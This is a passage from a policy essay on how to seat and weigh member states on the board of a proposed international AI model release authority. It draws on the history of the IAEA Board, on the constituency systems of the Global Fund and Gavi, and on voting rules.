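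Most of the twelve accepted that the leading nuclear powers should have assured seats. They argued more about the extra seats for uranium producers. Burma feared a monopoly, and Egypt said that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. Belgium claimed representation as a right, arguing that there would be no agency without producers. Most of Belgium's uranium came from the Congo, then its colony, which had no seat.

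India's delegate made the sharpest criticism, warning that the industrially advanced countries would dominate the Board and produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. India also proposed dividing the world into eight areas, and the statute uses India's list with only small changes to the names.

The twelve countries agreed on 23 seats. Five went to the most advanced countries and five to the most advanced in areas that those countries left unrepresented. Two went to other producers of uranium, one to a supplier of technical assistance, and ten to elected members. The elected share rose only from 38% in the American draft to 43%, but the areas, which India had proposed, changed which countries could be designated. In 1957 Brazil, India and South Africa took designated seats through their areas, as did Australia and Japan.

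India later became more favorable to the formula. In 1969 it praised the combination of geography with the continuous participation of the most advanced states. In 1994, when a working group proposed to examine closely how the Board designated members, India asked the Board to delete the proposal, saying the matter was not of immediate relevance. Brazil, also speaking for Argentina, preferred India's wording, and China wanted to leave the criteria alone. None of them said that it was protecting its own seat, and Brazil and Argentina had a reasonable argument that all the questions about the Board belonged together. But each of the four held a designated seat or took turns in one. A formula that admits the strongest developing countries gives them a reason to defend it against other developing countries, and India and Brazil could do the same if a release authority designated them.

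### The second seat for Africa and the Middle East

Seven of the ten elected seats in the 1956 bargain went to areas, one for each except North America. The other three were not assigned to any area. South Africa later told the Board that the twelve had an understanding that two of these would go to Latin America and one to the area that then combined Africa and the Middle East, giving that area two elected seats. The twelve did not write the understanding down, and some governments denied being bound by it.

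At the conference that adopted the statute, in New York in the autumn of 1956, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed an amendment guaranteeing the two seats. Mexico warned that Latin America would ask for its own guarantee if the amendment passed. The amendment would have written part of the Washington group's compromise into the statute, but the group's members had agreed to oppose any change to that compromise. By South Africa's account, the vote was a tie, so the amendment failed.

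The promise was not kept at the first election, in October 1957. Egypt won the seat reserved for Africa and the Middle East, but Morocco ran for one of the three other seats and lost to Guatemala, Peru and Turkey. Latin America got its two seats, but Turkey got the one that Africa and the Middle East had expected.

In 1960 the General Conference asked the Board to propose an amendment. Argentina suggested adding two designated seats. The Soviet Union wanted a new system that gave socialist, capitalist and neutral countries a third of the Board each. The Conference eventually adopted a joint plan from Iraq and Mexico, which raised the elected seats from 10 to 12 and reserved three for Latin America and three for Africa and the Middle East.

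At the same meeting in 1961, the Conference's annual election again chose no African country, although one was standing. India's governor called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". The United Kingdom then proposed that two African states join the Board's discussions without a vote, and Ghana and Tunisia agreed. A few governors described the arrangement as second-class membership. No African country won in the 1962 election either. The amendment took effect in February 1963, and that autumn the Conference elected Congo, Iran and Morocco to the three reserved seats, which only countries from the designated regions could fill.

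### From 25 seats to 35

The next enlargement followed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty required every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, and those states wanted more influence over the inspectors. By February 1970 a committee of the Board had eight competing plans. Pakistan, for example, argued that only the nuclear-weapon states, if anyone, deserved permanent seats. The Soviet Union preferred a board of 31 to one of 33 or more, reasoning that developing countries would have more weight in a smaller body.

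The General Conference approved the amendment by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. From 1973 the Board had 34 seats. The amendment abolished the places reserved for uranium producers and suppliers of technical assistance, made Africa a separate area, and raised the number of elected members from 12 to 22. It did more for developing countries than any other amendment, because it raised the elected members' share of the Board from just under half to almost two-thirds.

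The Board has barely grown since, while the agency has gained nearly 80 members. Mayhew gives the membership figures for the first three years in the table, and Egypt used them in a 1983 speech.

| Year | Designated | Elected | Total | Member states | Share of members on the Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 60 | 38% |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 103 | 33% |
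| 2026 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 182 | 19% |

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats on the Board, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa had 23% of the agency's members (25 of 109) but only 15% of the Board. Pakistan calculated that a state in either area waited over nine years on average for its turn, compared with less than six elsewhere. The United Kingdom doubted that a larger Board would work efficiently. The United States argued that technical advancement and financial support should count as well as geography. Bangladesh replied that the Americans had invented a definition of geography based on technical knowledge. Niger, a large uranium producer, thought it absurd that the regions supplying the fuel could not make themselves heard. In 1978 the sponsors cut their request to one seat for each area, but still failed.

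China's case took far less time. When the People's Republic joined in 1984, the Board recommended a tenth worldwide designated seat for it without any discussion, and the General Conference agreed. China took its place that year, although the amendment did not enter into force until 1990. Canada then questioned whether it was proper to reopen the issue of elected seats so soon after creating a designated one. The African states had been pressing their claim for seven years on the basis of their number and fairness, whereas China's claim rested on its being needed.

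In 1982 Spain proposed to end these contests by setting the number of seats with a formula. The agency's membership would be divided by an agreed number, so the Board would grow automatically as states joined. By 1985 Spain had settled on 44 seats. Belgium thought such a formula might be the only solution, partly because it preserved each bloc's power to block decisions. The United States argued that a 44-member Board would find it harder to reach consensus, that its chair would have to consult more governments, and that it might turn from an executive body into a legislature. Spain and its allies answered that a larger Board would be more transparent and would give the states that had been left out a share of the responsibility.

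Automatic growth in elected seats would suit a release authority, because a small founding membership would probably expand. But the American worry has some merit. If the IAEA had kept the 1973 ratio of elected seats to members, the General Conference would now elect 39 governors, and with the 13 designated ones the Board would have 52. A treaty could let the elected seats grow with the membership up to a fixed ceiling, say 30, so that the board could expand without becoming unmanageable.

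### The amendment of 1999 and the states without an area

In October 1999, after 22 years of talks, the General Conference approved an amendment to expand the Board from 35 to 43 seats. Five of the eight new seats would be designated and three elected, bringing the totals to 18 designated and 25 elected. The amendment has not entered into force, so developing countries have gained no seats from it.

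Two-thirds of the member states must accept the amendment, usually through their national procedures for treaties. By 2025, 68 had accepted it and the threshold was 120. The agency now has 182 members, so the threshold is 122. Mayhew puts the average at fewer than two new acceptances a year, and even at two a year, reaching the threshold would take more than 25 years. New members also tend to widen the gap unless they accept the amendment, because they raise the number of acceptances needed.

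The other condition, which is even harder to meet, is that the Board must adopt a list placing every member state in one of the eight areas, and 90% of those voting in the General Conference must confirm it. The main obstacle is where to place Israel. In 1998 the Arab members wrote that they could accept any solution that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace. The 90% rule and a requirement that any area affected by a later change must agree to it gave them that protection. When Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed, some replied that its mere existence would be too politically sensitive, and others that there were several lists.

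A state that belongs to no area can't stand for an elected seat. The IAEA's staff have no power to assign a state to an area, and no area has to admit one. A list circulated in 2023 had 17 states without an area, most of them developing countries, including Cambodia, Fiji, Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea and Tajikistan. Bahrain and Kazakhstan, which both signed the September statement on AI, were also on the list.

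Kazakhstan had been trying to join an area for about thirty years. Shortly before the 2025 General Conference, it announced it would stand for the Far East's seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was. This threatened to disrupt the meeting. After negotiations on the conference floor, the Far East group agreed to take Kazakhstan in if nobody objected by November, and nobody did. A group of governments sympathetic to the excluded states had suggested that any area that left an application unanswered should have to give up one of its elected seats once, so that an excluded state could fill it. The areas did not take up the idea. Twelve states were still without an area in September 2026, according to Mayhew.

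A new treaty can easily avoid this problem by adopting the UN's five regional groups, which the IAEA's African members preferred to the eight areas in 1995, and letting any state without a group stand for the floating seats. It should not let an area's existing members decide which states join it, because they gain nothing by admitting another competitor for the same few places.

### Seven criteria without weights

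By the 1990s several governments wanted the Board to define "most advanced". Tunisia and South Korea asked for clear criteria and a process open to scrutiny. Switzerland thought the phrase acceptable if somebody explained how to apply it. France's governor disagreed, arguing in 1994 that nobody could measure advancement by, for example, adding up megawatts, and that trying to define it might produce unexpected or disputed results.

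An expert group open to all member states began work in 1995 and produced the list in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997). The list has seven criteria, each with indicators.

| Criterion | Main indicators |
|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Number of power and research reactors; generating capacity, in total and per person; nuclear share of electricity; operating experience; ability to design, build and dismantle reactors and make major components |
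| Source material and fuel cycle | Production of uranium; capacity to convert and enrich it, make fuel, reprocess used fuel and store waste |
| Radiation protection and safety | Independent regulator; adherence to safety conventions; monitoring; trained staff |
| Research and development | Published papers; budget, in total and as a share of national income; researchers with doctorates; patents |
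| Other applications | Production and use of radioisotopes; uses in medicine, food, farming, water and industry |
| International collaboration | Training courses, trainees received and experts lent; contributions to the IAEA's funds |
| Safeguards and non-proliferation | Membership of the non-proliferation treaty; inspection agreements; nuclear-weapon-free zones; commitment to disarmament |

The experts sorted the indicators into those that could be counted, those that would need a yes, a no or a grade, and those that would be difficult to evaluate. They put question marks against financial contributions and the entire last criterion, because states disagreed about including them. The rest had a fair amount of support, but the experts could not agree on how much each criterion should count.

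Weights are not technically hard to set. Three experts, Aamodt, Binner and Böhm, had produced a set in 1989, which Belgium circulated again in 1995. They gave a weight of 7 each to reactors and industry and to the fuel cycle, 5 each to safety and research, 3 each to collaboration and other applications, and 1 to mining natural uranium. An assessor would mark a country from 0 to 7 on each item, multiply each mark by the weight, and add up the results:

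total = 7 × industry + 7 × fuel cycle + 5 × safety + 5 × research + 3 × collaboration + 3 × applications + 1 × uranium

The highest possible total is 217. A country that is the world's best uranium producer but has no other nuclear activity scores 7 points, the same as a country that gets the lowest passing mark, 1 out of 7, for its reactors and nothing for anything else. Niger argued in 1977 that producing uranium entitled a region to be heard, but this scale gives uranium production very little weight.

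The chairman of the Board reported the failure in 1997 without giving a reason. One likely reason is that fixed weights would have let anyone with the data work out which countries would gain or lose seats. Unweighted criteria put no government at a disadvantage, since every country can find one on which it does well. A heavy weight on generating capacity would have helped Ukraine and South Korea. A heavy weight on the last criterion would have hurt India, which has never joined the non-proliferation treaty. The Philippines had gone further, proposing that only parties to that treaty or a comparable arrangement should sit on the Board. The choice between total capacity and capacity per person would also affect who gains a seat, because the first favours large countries and the second small, rich ones.

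The chairman proposed that the Board treat the criteria as guidelines, without weights, since agreement on weighting was perhaps not even possible. His package would also have dropped the worldwide category and given each area a fixed number of designated seats, 17 in all. Latin America would have had two, enough for Argentina and Brazil to stop alternating. The Middle East and South Asia would also have had two, which might have given Pakistan a seat alongside India. Africa would have kept its one seat. The African Group proposed a version with 18 seats, the extra one going to Africa, and the package failed.

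### "Most advanced" in artificial intelligence

A release authority that copied the IAEA would need a list of its own. Most of the nuclear criteria have a rough counterpart.

| Criterion for AI | Possible indicators | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Capacity of AI data centres, in total or per person | A foreign company may own the centre, or rent it from abroad |
| Frontier developers | Number of companies that have trained a model above a set capability | A company may have its head office, staff and machines in different countries |
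| Open-weight releases | Number, capability and use of models with published weights | Countries earn credit for the conduct that the authority may have to restrain |
| Evaluation institutes | Public bodies able to test models; their staff, independence and range of languages | Quality is harder to judge than existence |
| Researchers | Number working in the country, in total or per person | Many trained in one country and work in another |

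According to Okolo and Raji's figures, China leads in AI patents and the United States in data centres. The choice of indicator would therefore decide which of them ranked first, but both would have a seat either way. The weights given to each indicator matter more for the countries ranked just below them, because a developing country would have its best chance of designation in that group.

The following illustration uses imaginary countries and invented marks from 0 to 7. A and B are large host states, and B publishes more of its model weights than A. C is a rich country that has bought many data centres but has few researchers. D has many researchers and a competent public testing institute but much less computing power. E is a very poor country. Three designated seats are available. The five criteria, in column order, have industry weights of 7, 7, 5, 3 and 3 and assessment weights of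 3, 3, 5, 7 and 7.

| Country | Computing power | Developers | Open-weight releases | Evaluation institutes | Researchers | Total, industry weights | Total, assessment weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 157 | 153 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 152 | 148 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 89 | 61 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 75 | 95 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 14 |

A and B get seats under both sets of weights. C takes the third seat under the industry weights, and D takes it under the assessment weights. The United Arab Emirates somewhat resembles C, and India somewhat resembles D, so the Emirates would probably support the industry weights and India the assessment weights. E gets no seat under either set and would depend entirely on elected seats.

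Scoring countries on open-weight releases also creates a bad incentive. In the table, D trails C by 14 points under the industry weights. D could win the seat by publishing enough models to raise its mark for open-weight releases from 2 to 5, which would add 15 points. A government might then press its companies to publish weights so that it could join the body that decides whether publishing is safe. The Philippines' nuclear research institute dealt with a similar problem in its 1995 criteria. It observed that building a bomb takes great technical skill, but argued that the ability to make weapons should not count because the IAEA exists for peaceful uses. A release authority could reasonably leave releases out of the score for the same reason, although countries whose companies publish many models, China above all, would object.

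There is a good case for giving evaluation the most weight, because the board would use that skill in its own work and a testing institute costs far less than a frontier developer. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, although it has no frontier developer. A government that built a better institute to win a seat would leave the authority better equipped, while one that bought data centres for that purpose would not. The weakness is that somebody has to judge the institutes' quality, and a government could save money by setting up a sham one.

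The boundaries of the areas could matter as much as the weights. The IAEA puts India and China in separate areas, so India would get a seat as the most advanced country in its area even if it fell outside the world's top ten. The UN puts both in its Asia-Pacific group. If a treaty applied the IAEA's clause to the UN groups, China's place in the top ten would mean the group was already represented, and India, if outside the top ten, would have no claim to a designated seat, just as Pakistan has none now. The five UN groups are the better choice for elections because almost every state belongs to one. For designated seats, a treaty could divide the larger groups into smaller areas, or give each group two seats and bar host states from filling both.

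## Seats by constituency: the Global Fund and Gavi

The IAEA leaves about four in five of its members off the Board at any time, and some of them wait many years for a turn. In a constituency system, by contrast, a group of countries permanently shares one seat, chooses someone to fill it, and tells that person what to argue for. Two large health funds largely govern themselves this way. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for prevention and treatment in poorer countries, and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, helps them obtain vaccines. Both also give seats to charities and companies, so they offer some guidance on whether an AI authority should give seats to AI developers.

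### How a constituency seat works

Countries first have to form groups. The bylaws of the Global Fund (2022) give developing countries one seat for each of the six World Health Organization (WHO) regions, and a second seat for Africa. Donors choose their own partners. Canada, Switzerland and Australia share a seat, for example, while the United States has its own. Gavi has five groups of donors, each built around a large "anchor donor", and five groups of implementing countries, which carry out the programmes it pays for.

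Each group then chooses its board member by its own rules. Under Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020), a committee can reject the choice only if the person lacks the minimum qualifications or the group broke its own rules. The group can appeal a rejection to the full board, and it can replace its member at any time. If it names nobody for more than a year, it loses the seat unless the board grants an exception.

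The group also names an alternate, who can attend meetings and vote when the member is absent. The alternate often comes from another country, so two governments have direct access at the same time. According to the Global Fund's *Members*, South Africa's deputy health minister now represents Eastern and Southern Africa, and a senior official from Tanzania's health ministry is the alternate.

The fund's staff send out the papers before a meeting, and at Gavi they should do so at least ten business days ahead. A coordinator called a focal point typically passes the papers to the governments in the group, collects comments and helps draft a position. The governments in a well-run group settle their differences before the meeting, but if the group is badly run, few of them reply and the member decides alone.

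A country that disagrees with its group has few options. Each member of the Global Fund's board has a single vote, so the country can ask its group's member to mention its objection, or try to have someone else chosen next time. Gavi has a procedure for disputes over who should hold a group's seat, but it doesn't cover disputes over how the holder should vote. The group tries to settle the dispute first, and the board steps in if it can't.

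Constituencies can therefore hide a lot of opposition. Suppose seven groups of 11 countries each vote on a proposal. In four groups, six countries support it and five oppose it, and in the other three, every country opposes it. The proposal wins by four seats to three with the support of only 24 of the 77 countries.

Malawi would still gain from belonging to a group. If the group had 20 countries and the seat changed hands every two years, Malawi would hold it for two years in every 40, which is no better than ordinary rotation. But during the other 38 years it would see the papers, could comment on every decision, and would know which delegate to complain to.

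### Who sits on the two boards

The table gives the voting seats. The Global Fund's figures come from its bylaws, and Gavi's totals come from its description of its board, updated in May (Gavi, 2026).

| Voting members | Global Fund | Gavi |
|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | 8 | 5 |
| Implementing-country governments or regions | 7 | 5 |
| Civil society and affected communities | 3 | 1 |
| Companies | 1 | 2 |
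| Foundations | 1 | 1 |
| WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank | 0 | 3 |
| Research and technical health institutes | 0 | 1 |
| Independent individuals | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 27 |

The Global Fund has another eight non-voting members. They are the chair, the vice-chair, the executive director, and representatives of the WHO, the UN's AIDS programme, the World Bank (which looks after the fund's money), other health partnerships, and donors too small to have a vote. Gavi's only non-voting member is its chief executive.

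The Global Fund divides its 20 votes into two halves. One half belongs to the donor governments, the foundation and the company, and the other to the implementing countries and the three civil-society members, one of whom comes from a charity in a rich country. A decision needs enough support in both halves (the next section explains the rule). The posts of chair and vice-chair alternate between the halves every three years. Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, became chair in October 2026. The new vice-chair, Javier Hourcade Bellocq, previously worked in the delegations for Latin America and for communities living with the three diseases.

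Gavi has no such division. Implementing countries have five of its 27 votes (19%), compared with seven of 20 (35%) at the Global Fund. Donor governments also have five votes at Gavi, so neither group can win a vote without support from other members, the largest group of which is the nine independents.

Donor seats on both boards have changed since early 2025. In May 2025 the Global Fund's *Constituencies* listed Japan alone in a seat that it now shares with South Korea. The United States lost its seat at Gavi. Gavi's donors divide their five seats among themselves according to how much each has pledged, and the United States had not made a pledge, as Devex's *US loses Gavi board seat after withholding funding* reported.

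In July 2026 the American government announced that it would release $600 million to Gavi. *US says it will not fund WHO through Gavi* (Turan, 2026) reported that Gavi had agreed in return to work towards replacing vaccines that contain mercury. Teknisk Ukeblad's *USA frigir midler til vaksinealliansen Gavi umiddelbart* added that the Americans expected to rejoin the board. Even without a seat, they had won a commitment about which vaccines children in other countries would receive. No implementing country could have bargained this way, because none had $600 million to withhold.

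### Members who represent no one

Gavi's independent members serve in a personal capacity and have no professional connection with its work. Gavi looks for people with experience in fields such as auditing, investment, law, fundraising and health care. These members can question a spending plan without worrying about how it would affect a particular government or company, and they can make it harder for donors and recipients to vote as fixed blocs.

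This system's weakness is that somebody has to choose the independents. A subcommittee of Gavi's board recruits them, and its terms of reference added a representative of the implementing countries only in late 2025, according to Gavi's *Governance Committee Chair Report* (2025). Those countries have since asked for more diversity among the independents. The request is important because nine independents drawn mostly from rich countries could easily outvote the five implementing members while appearing neutral.

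The Global Fund avoids this argument by giving votes only to people who represent a constituency. A release authority might still want two or three independents, particularly to oversee its finances and procedures. Independents with technical knowledge would be harder to find, because many people who understand frontier models well have worked for a developer or may want to. The authority could require candidates not to have worked in the industry for several years, and let developing countries choose half of the recruitment panel.

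### How well implementing countries use their seats

Donors usually send officials who have a ministry to support them. All eight donor members of the Global Fund's board work for a government or the European Commission. Of the seven regional members, only three are ministers or senior ministry officials, from Nigeria, South Africa and the Maldives. The other four are a Tunisian hospital's head of infectious diseases, a manager at an international health organisation, an independent consultant, and a health manager at a theatre company in Vanuatu.

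These four may know more about HIV or malaria programmes than most ministers do, and they may stay on after a change of government, but none of them can commit a government to anything. This is tolerable on a health fund because a country that dislikes a decision can still negotiate over its own grant. A release authority would need governments to enforce its rulings, so its regional members would need closer ties to the relevant ministries.

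Turnover is another weakness. Gavi puts its implementing countries in the Americas and Europe into one group. Gavi's *Board and Committee minutes* (2024) show the group's seat passing from Armenia to Honduras in January 2025, for a term due to run until the end of 2027. In June 2026, the Governance Committee recommended a new member, Eduardo Midence, for a term with the same end date (Gavi, 2026), so the previous member had apparently left about halfway through. Donor seats change hands too, as when Germany took over from France in another group in January 2025. But a new Honduran member may not have what a new German member has in Berlin, colleagues who have followed Gavi for years.

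The Global Fund pays for some of the missing support. Its board approved a constituency funding policy in November 2009, and its *Constituency Funding Policy* (2016) sets out the later arrangements. The money goes only to groups in the implementers' half and supports each group's own work and some joint activities, to help members take an informed part in decisions. The two groups for sub-Saharan Africa also have a joint office in Addis Ababa, the African Constituency Bureau, which analyses board papers and helps them prepare positions.

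The Global Fund's inspector general reviewed this funding by interviewing and surveying a sample of the board that included all ten implementer groups, and by checking budgets, spending reports and accounting records for 2013 and 2014. These methods are reasonable for tracing the money but weaker for judging whether the groups gained influence, since people who receive funding have a reason to praise it and accounts don't show whether a meeting changed anyone's vote.

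In 2023–24 the consultancy Morrow Sodali assessed the whole governance system for the Global Fund. According to Aidspan, a Kenyan organisation that monitors the fund, the focal points of donor and implementer groups had few opportunities to talk to one another and mostly did so informally. Morrow Sodali recommended more regular contact, and that the fund's Ethics and Governance Committee question nominations of committee members who lacked the necessary skills and bring in outsiders only when no constituency was likely to have the expertise. This is a good order for a release authority to follow, because it improves the constituencies' own choices before replacing them.

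Gavi had also hired the consultancy Universalia to evaluate developing countries' part in its governance. In April 2025, Gavi considered a larger change, a staff proposal to group implementing countries by type of programme instead of by region. The categories would have been high-impact countries, fragile countries and those in conflict, middle-income countries, and a "core" category for the rest. According to Gavi's minutes (2025), the chief executive supported the plan because middle-income countries had too much representation and African countries needed more.

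Members of the Governance Committee endorsed the idea but saw problems. Neighbouring countries often share a language and agree more easily on a representative, and a category with very few countries could have too much weight. Since Gavi's constituencies organise themselves, the decision was up to the implementing countries, and they preferred to keep the regional groups. They asked instead for wider reforms to strengthen their role in decisions. Their reaction is understandable, because new categories would have redistributed influence among them without increasing their influence as a group.

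By March 2026 the implementing countries' caucus was asking for stronger representation on Gavi's board and for committee leadership posts, according to Gavi's *Governance Committee meeting* (2026). Committee members wanted implementing countries to have more of a voice but worried about enlarging the board. Gavi's statutes require two representative members for every independent member, so adding two implementing countries would also mean finding another independent member. Any change to the statutes needs the approval of a Swiss regulator.

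Gavi's *Governance Committee Chair Report* (2026) passed the requests on to an external evaluation of the board. In July, however, Mekdes Daba, Ethiopia's health minister, became vice-chair of the board and chair of the Governance Committee, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Doubles Down On Global Immunization Drive, Targets 500 Million More Children*. The vice-chair helps to set the agenda, but the post brings the constituency no extra vote. Under the 2020 procedures, a constituency's board member who becomes vice-chair stops speaking and voting for it, and the alternate does so instead.

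The Global Fund had a similar debate in mid-2026, while looking for ways to close a $130 million gap in its operating budget. Some implementing countries wanted a review of the board's composition to better reflect the places most affected by the three diseases. Many members also warned that smaller delegations, or more work outside formal meetings, could harm groups with few staff. This account comes from the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026), and the delegation has an interest in the outcome because it holds one of the implementers' seats. The warning is still plausible, because a donor ministry can take on an extra video meeting more easily than a focal point who coordinates 20 countries.

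### Constituencies for a release authority

Donors and recipients on the health boards need each other. In Malawi, for example, donors need local clinics to treat tuberculosis, and the clinics need the donors' money, so both sides lose something if they fail to agree on a grant. Money is also easy to divide, so a group that loses one argument can get more in the next round.

A release authority would mostly permit or forbid releases. When it refused one, the developer and its host state would lose business and get no obvious benefit in return. Developing countries could promise to comply with the ruling, but most have no frontier developer to restrain. Giving them half the seats would let them obstruct decisions without giving the host states much reason to bargain with them.

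The authority could create more to bargain over. For example, a host state that wanted a model banned might pay for hosted access in countries that had hoped to run it themselves. A developer that wanted approval might have to accept tests in more languages, or a period of hosted access before publication. Such deals would make the board's work somewhat more like dividing a budget.

The following sketch uses the 24-seat board described earlier. It gives developing countries half the votes and groups China with the other host states.

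| Constituency | Votes | Possible way of filling the seats |
|---|---|---|
| Host states | 4 | China and the United States have one each; the rest share two |
| Other high-income states | 6 | Regional groups choose |
| Developing countries in Africa | 5 | Subregional groups choose |
| Developing countries in Asia and the Pacific | 4 | Subregional groups choose |
| Developing countries in Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | Subregional groups choose |
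| Developing countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia | 1 | The region chooses |
| Civil society | 2 | Organisations in rich and developing countries choose one each |
| Security researchers | 0 | One non-voting member |
| Open-weight developers | 0 | One non-voting member |
| Developers of hosted models | 0 | One non-voting member |

The roughly 130 developing countries would form 12 groups of around 11 members each. Least developed countries could have first claim on some of the seats, or on the post of alternate whenever a larger country held the seat.

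The civil-society votes would cause an argument with the host states, because the civil-society member from developing countries could side with those countries' 12 governments and give them a 13th vote and a majority. The governments couldn't count on that vote, though, because a digital-rights group in Nairobi, for example, may trust its own government less than it trusts a foreign regulator.

The Global Fund reserves one of its civil-society seats for someone who lives with HIV or comes from a community affected by tuberculosis or malaria. An AI authority would have trouble copying this because those affected by a release may want opposite rulings, such as a hospital that depends on a published model and a pensioner who lost her savings to a fraudster using one. Letting both give evidence would be fairer than expecting one member to speak for them.

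Security researchers, who look for weaknesses in software and AI models, are also divided. Many need published weights for their work, but they know better than most people how attackers could use them. Some are paid by developers. They also have no single association that could choose a delegate and agree on a position, so the sketch lets them speak but not vote.

Secrecy would be a problem for every shared seat. A delegate for 11 African countries can't consult them about a confidential dossier that only she may read, and sending the dossier to 11 capitals would increase the risk of a leak. If she consults nobody, she is in effect an independent member. Her group could instead give her standing instructions, for example to oppose any release that evaluators have not tested in the region's main languages. She would apply these to each case and explain her vote afterwards. Eleven governments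 could hardly agree on a position from scratch in ten business days, but they could agree on general instructions once a year.

The groups would need staff to do this well. Three analysts for each of the 12 developing-country groups would cost $5.4 million a year, at a rough guess of $150,000 per analyst including travel. That money should come from the authority's general budget, because a group would have trouble opposing a developer or host state that paid its analysts.

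### Whether developers should have a seat

Both health boards include company representatives despite the conflict of interest. Gavi funds vaccine purchases, and two of its board members come from vaccine manufacturers, one from industrialised countries and one from developing countries. The Developing Countries Vaccine Manufacturers Network (DCVMN) fills the second seat. Under its rules (DCVMN 2014), the network's executive committee chooses the chief executive or a senior vice-president of a member company. In June 2026 Gavi's Governance Committee recommended Mahima Datla, who runs the Indian manufacturer Biological E, for the seat. The private sector's alternate member on the Global Fund's board works for Merck, which makes HIV medicines.

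Manufacturers are useful on the board because a large buyer of vaccines has to know years in advance how much the factories can produce, and manufacturers have that information. Gavi tries to limit conflicts of interest by making members declare their interests and having a separate committee for market-sensitive decisions. In 2012 it restructured its Executive Committee to simplify how it handled commercially sensitive matters. The manufacturers gave up their place on that committee but stayed on the board, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI "strengthens governance structure"* (2012).

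Safeguards of this kind are useful when only some decisions affect a company's sales, but almost all of a release authority's decisions would. If a company that publishes its weights had a vote, it would have to leave the room when its own model came up. It would also have an interest in decisions on other companies' models, because a refusal would remove a competitor and an approval would set a precedent it could use. If it left for those too, it would rarely vote. Letting it vote only on thresholds would not help much, since it could argue for a limit just above what it planned to publish next year.

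Companies that sell access to hosted models have the opposite conflict of interest, because they gain when the authority stops a rival from giving away a similar model. Seating one company of each kind might cancel out their biases, but the two could also combine against everyone else, for example to keep the tests short and the fees low.

Open-weight developers often share developing countries' interest in access, so those countries would lose an ally if the developers had no vote. A Kenyan university that wants to run a published model, for example, would usually want the same ruling as the model's developer. But the university could make that case itself, and it would have no financial stake in the company. A separate seat for developers from developing countries, like Gavi's seat for vaccine makers from those countries, would revive the dispute over China. Alibaba or DeepSeek would be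 a strong candidate if Chinese companies were eligible, and there would be few other candidates if they were not.

It would be better to treat a developer as a party to its own case. The company could submit evidence, answer the evaluators' questions and correct factual mistakes, then leave before the board discussed the ruling. The non-voting members from industry could join discussions of general policy on the same terms. None of this would stop a host state's delegate from defending a national champion, or a company from offering a small country cheap access before an important vote. The authority should therefore require every member, including governments, to disclose meetings with developers and any money, computing power or discounted services received from them.

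## How votes are counted and what happens when the board cannot agree

Suppose a board of 24 splits 13 to 11 over whether to allow a model's release. Depending on the voting rule, the 13 win, the 11 win, or neither side does. If neither side wins, a default rule determines whether the release goes ahead. A treaty could give developing countries half the seats and still take away most of the benefit through either the voting rule or the default rule.

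### Simple majorities, two-thirds majorities and vetoes

Under a simple majority, a proposal passes if more than half the votes are in favour. The IAEA Board decides most questions this way. Under its *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* (1989), each governor has one vote, a tied proposal fails, and a governor who abstains counts as not voting.

If abstentions are not counted, a minority of the board can pass a decision. In September 2026 the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, according to diplomats cited by Al-Monitor (2026). Fourteen votes in favour would have been enough, although the Board has 35 members. An earlier resolution on Iran, published by the IAEA (2026) in June, passed by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions, and 13 votes would have been enough. If a release authority with 24 members copied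 this rule, 12 undecided governments could abstain and leave seven of the other 12 to approve an irreversible release. Requiring votes in favour from 13 of all 24 members would prevent that. But absences, like abstentions, would then have the same effect as votes against, which would disadvantage small delegations that can't attend every meeting.

The IAEA Board needs a two-thirds majority to set the budget, appoint the director general or change its own rules. It also needs two-thirds to reconsider a proposal within four months of adopting or rejecting it. A similar rule would stop a developer from bringing a refused model back to every meeting until its opponents gave up. The rule would matter less for approvals, because reversing an approval would not recall copies of the model that had already been released.

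The IAEA also lets a simple majority of its Board add to the list of subjects that require a two-thirds vote. Copying this rule would be risky, because 13 members of a release authority's board could raise the requirement to two-thirds for a particular model just before the vote on it. The treaty should fix the list in advance.

The larger the required majority, the smaller the blocking minority, which is the smallest group whose refusal stops a decision. On a 24-member board, 12 members can block a proposal that needs 13 votes, and nine can block one that needs 16. A member with a veto can block a proposal alone.

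Russia, China and Niger cast the three votes against the September resolution on Iran, according to GDN Online's *IAEA reports Tehran to UN Security Council*. The Board still sent the case to the Security Council, but Russia and China have vetoes there, so the Council is unlikely to take concrete action. A release authority that relied on the Council to enforce its rulings would have the same problem. The United States and China, the two leading host states, could each veto enforcement against their own companies, however the authority's board had voted.

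### Consensus

A decision by consensus passes if no member objects, even if some have doubts. Iran's mission to the IAEA complained that the September resolution was adopted "nonconsensually". This was a political complaint, since the rules allow a vote.

Many boards try to avoid voting, but their voting rules still matter. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, has a council that makes all its decisions by consensus, according to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)*. The IMF typically does the same, but Chatham House's *The IMF must keep pace with a changing world economy* (2025) adds that members' voting weights still strongly influence the Fund's policy. A director who knows she would lose a vote has a weak bargaining position in the negotiations beforehand.

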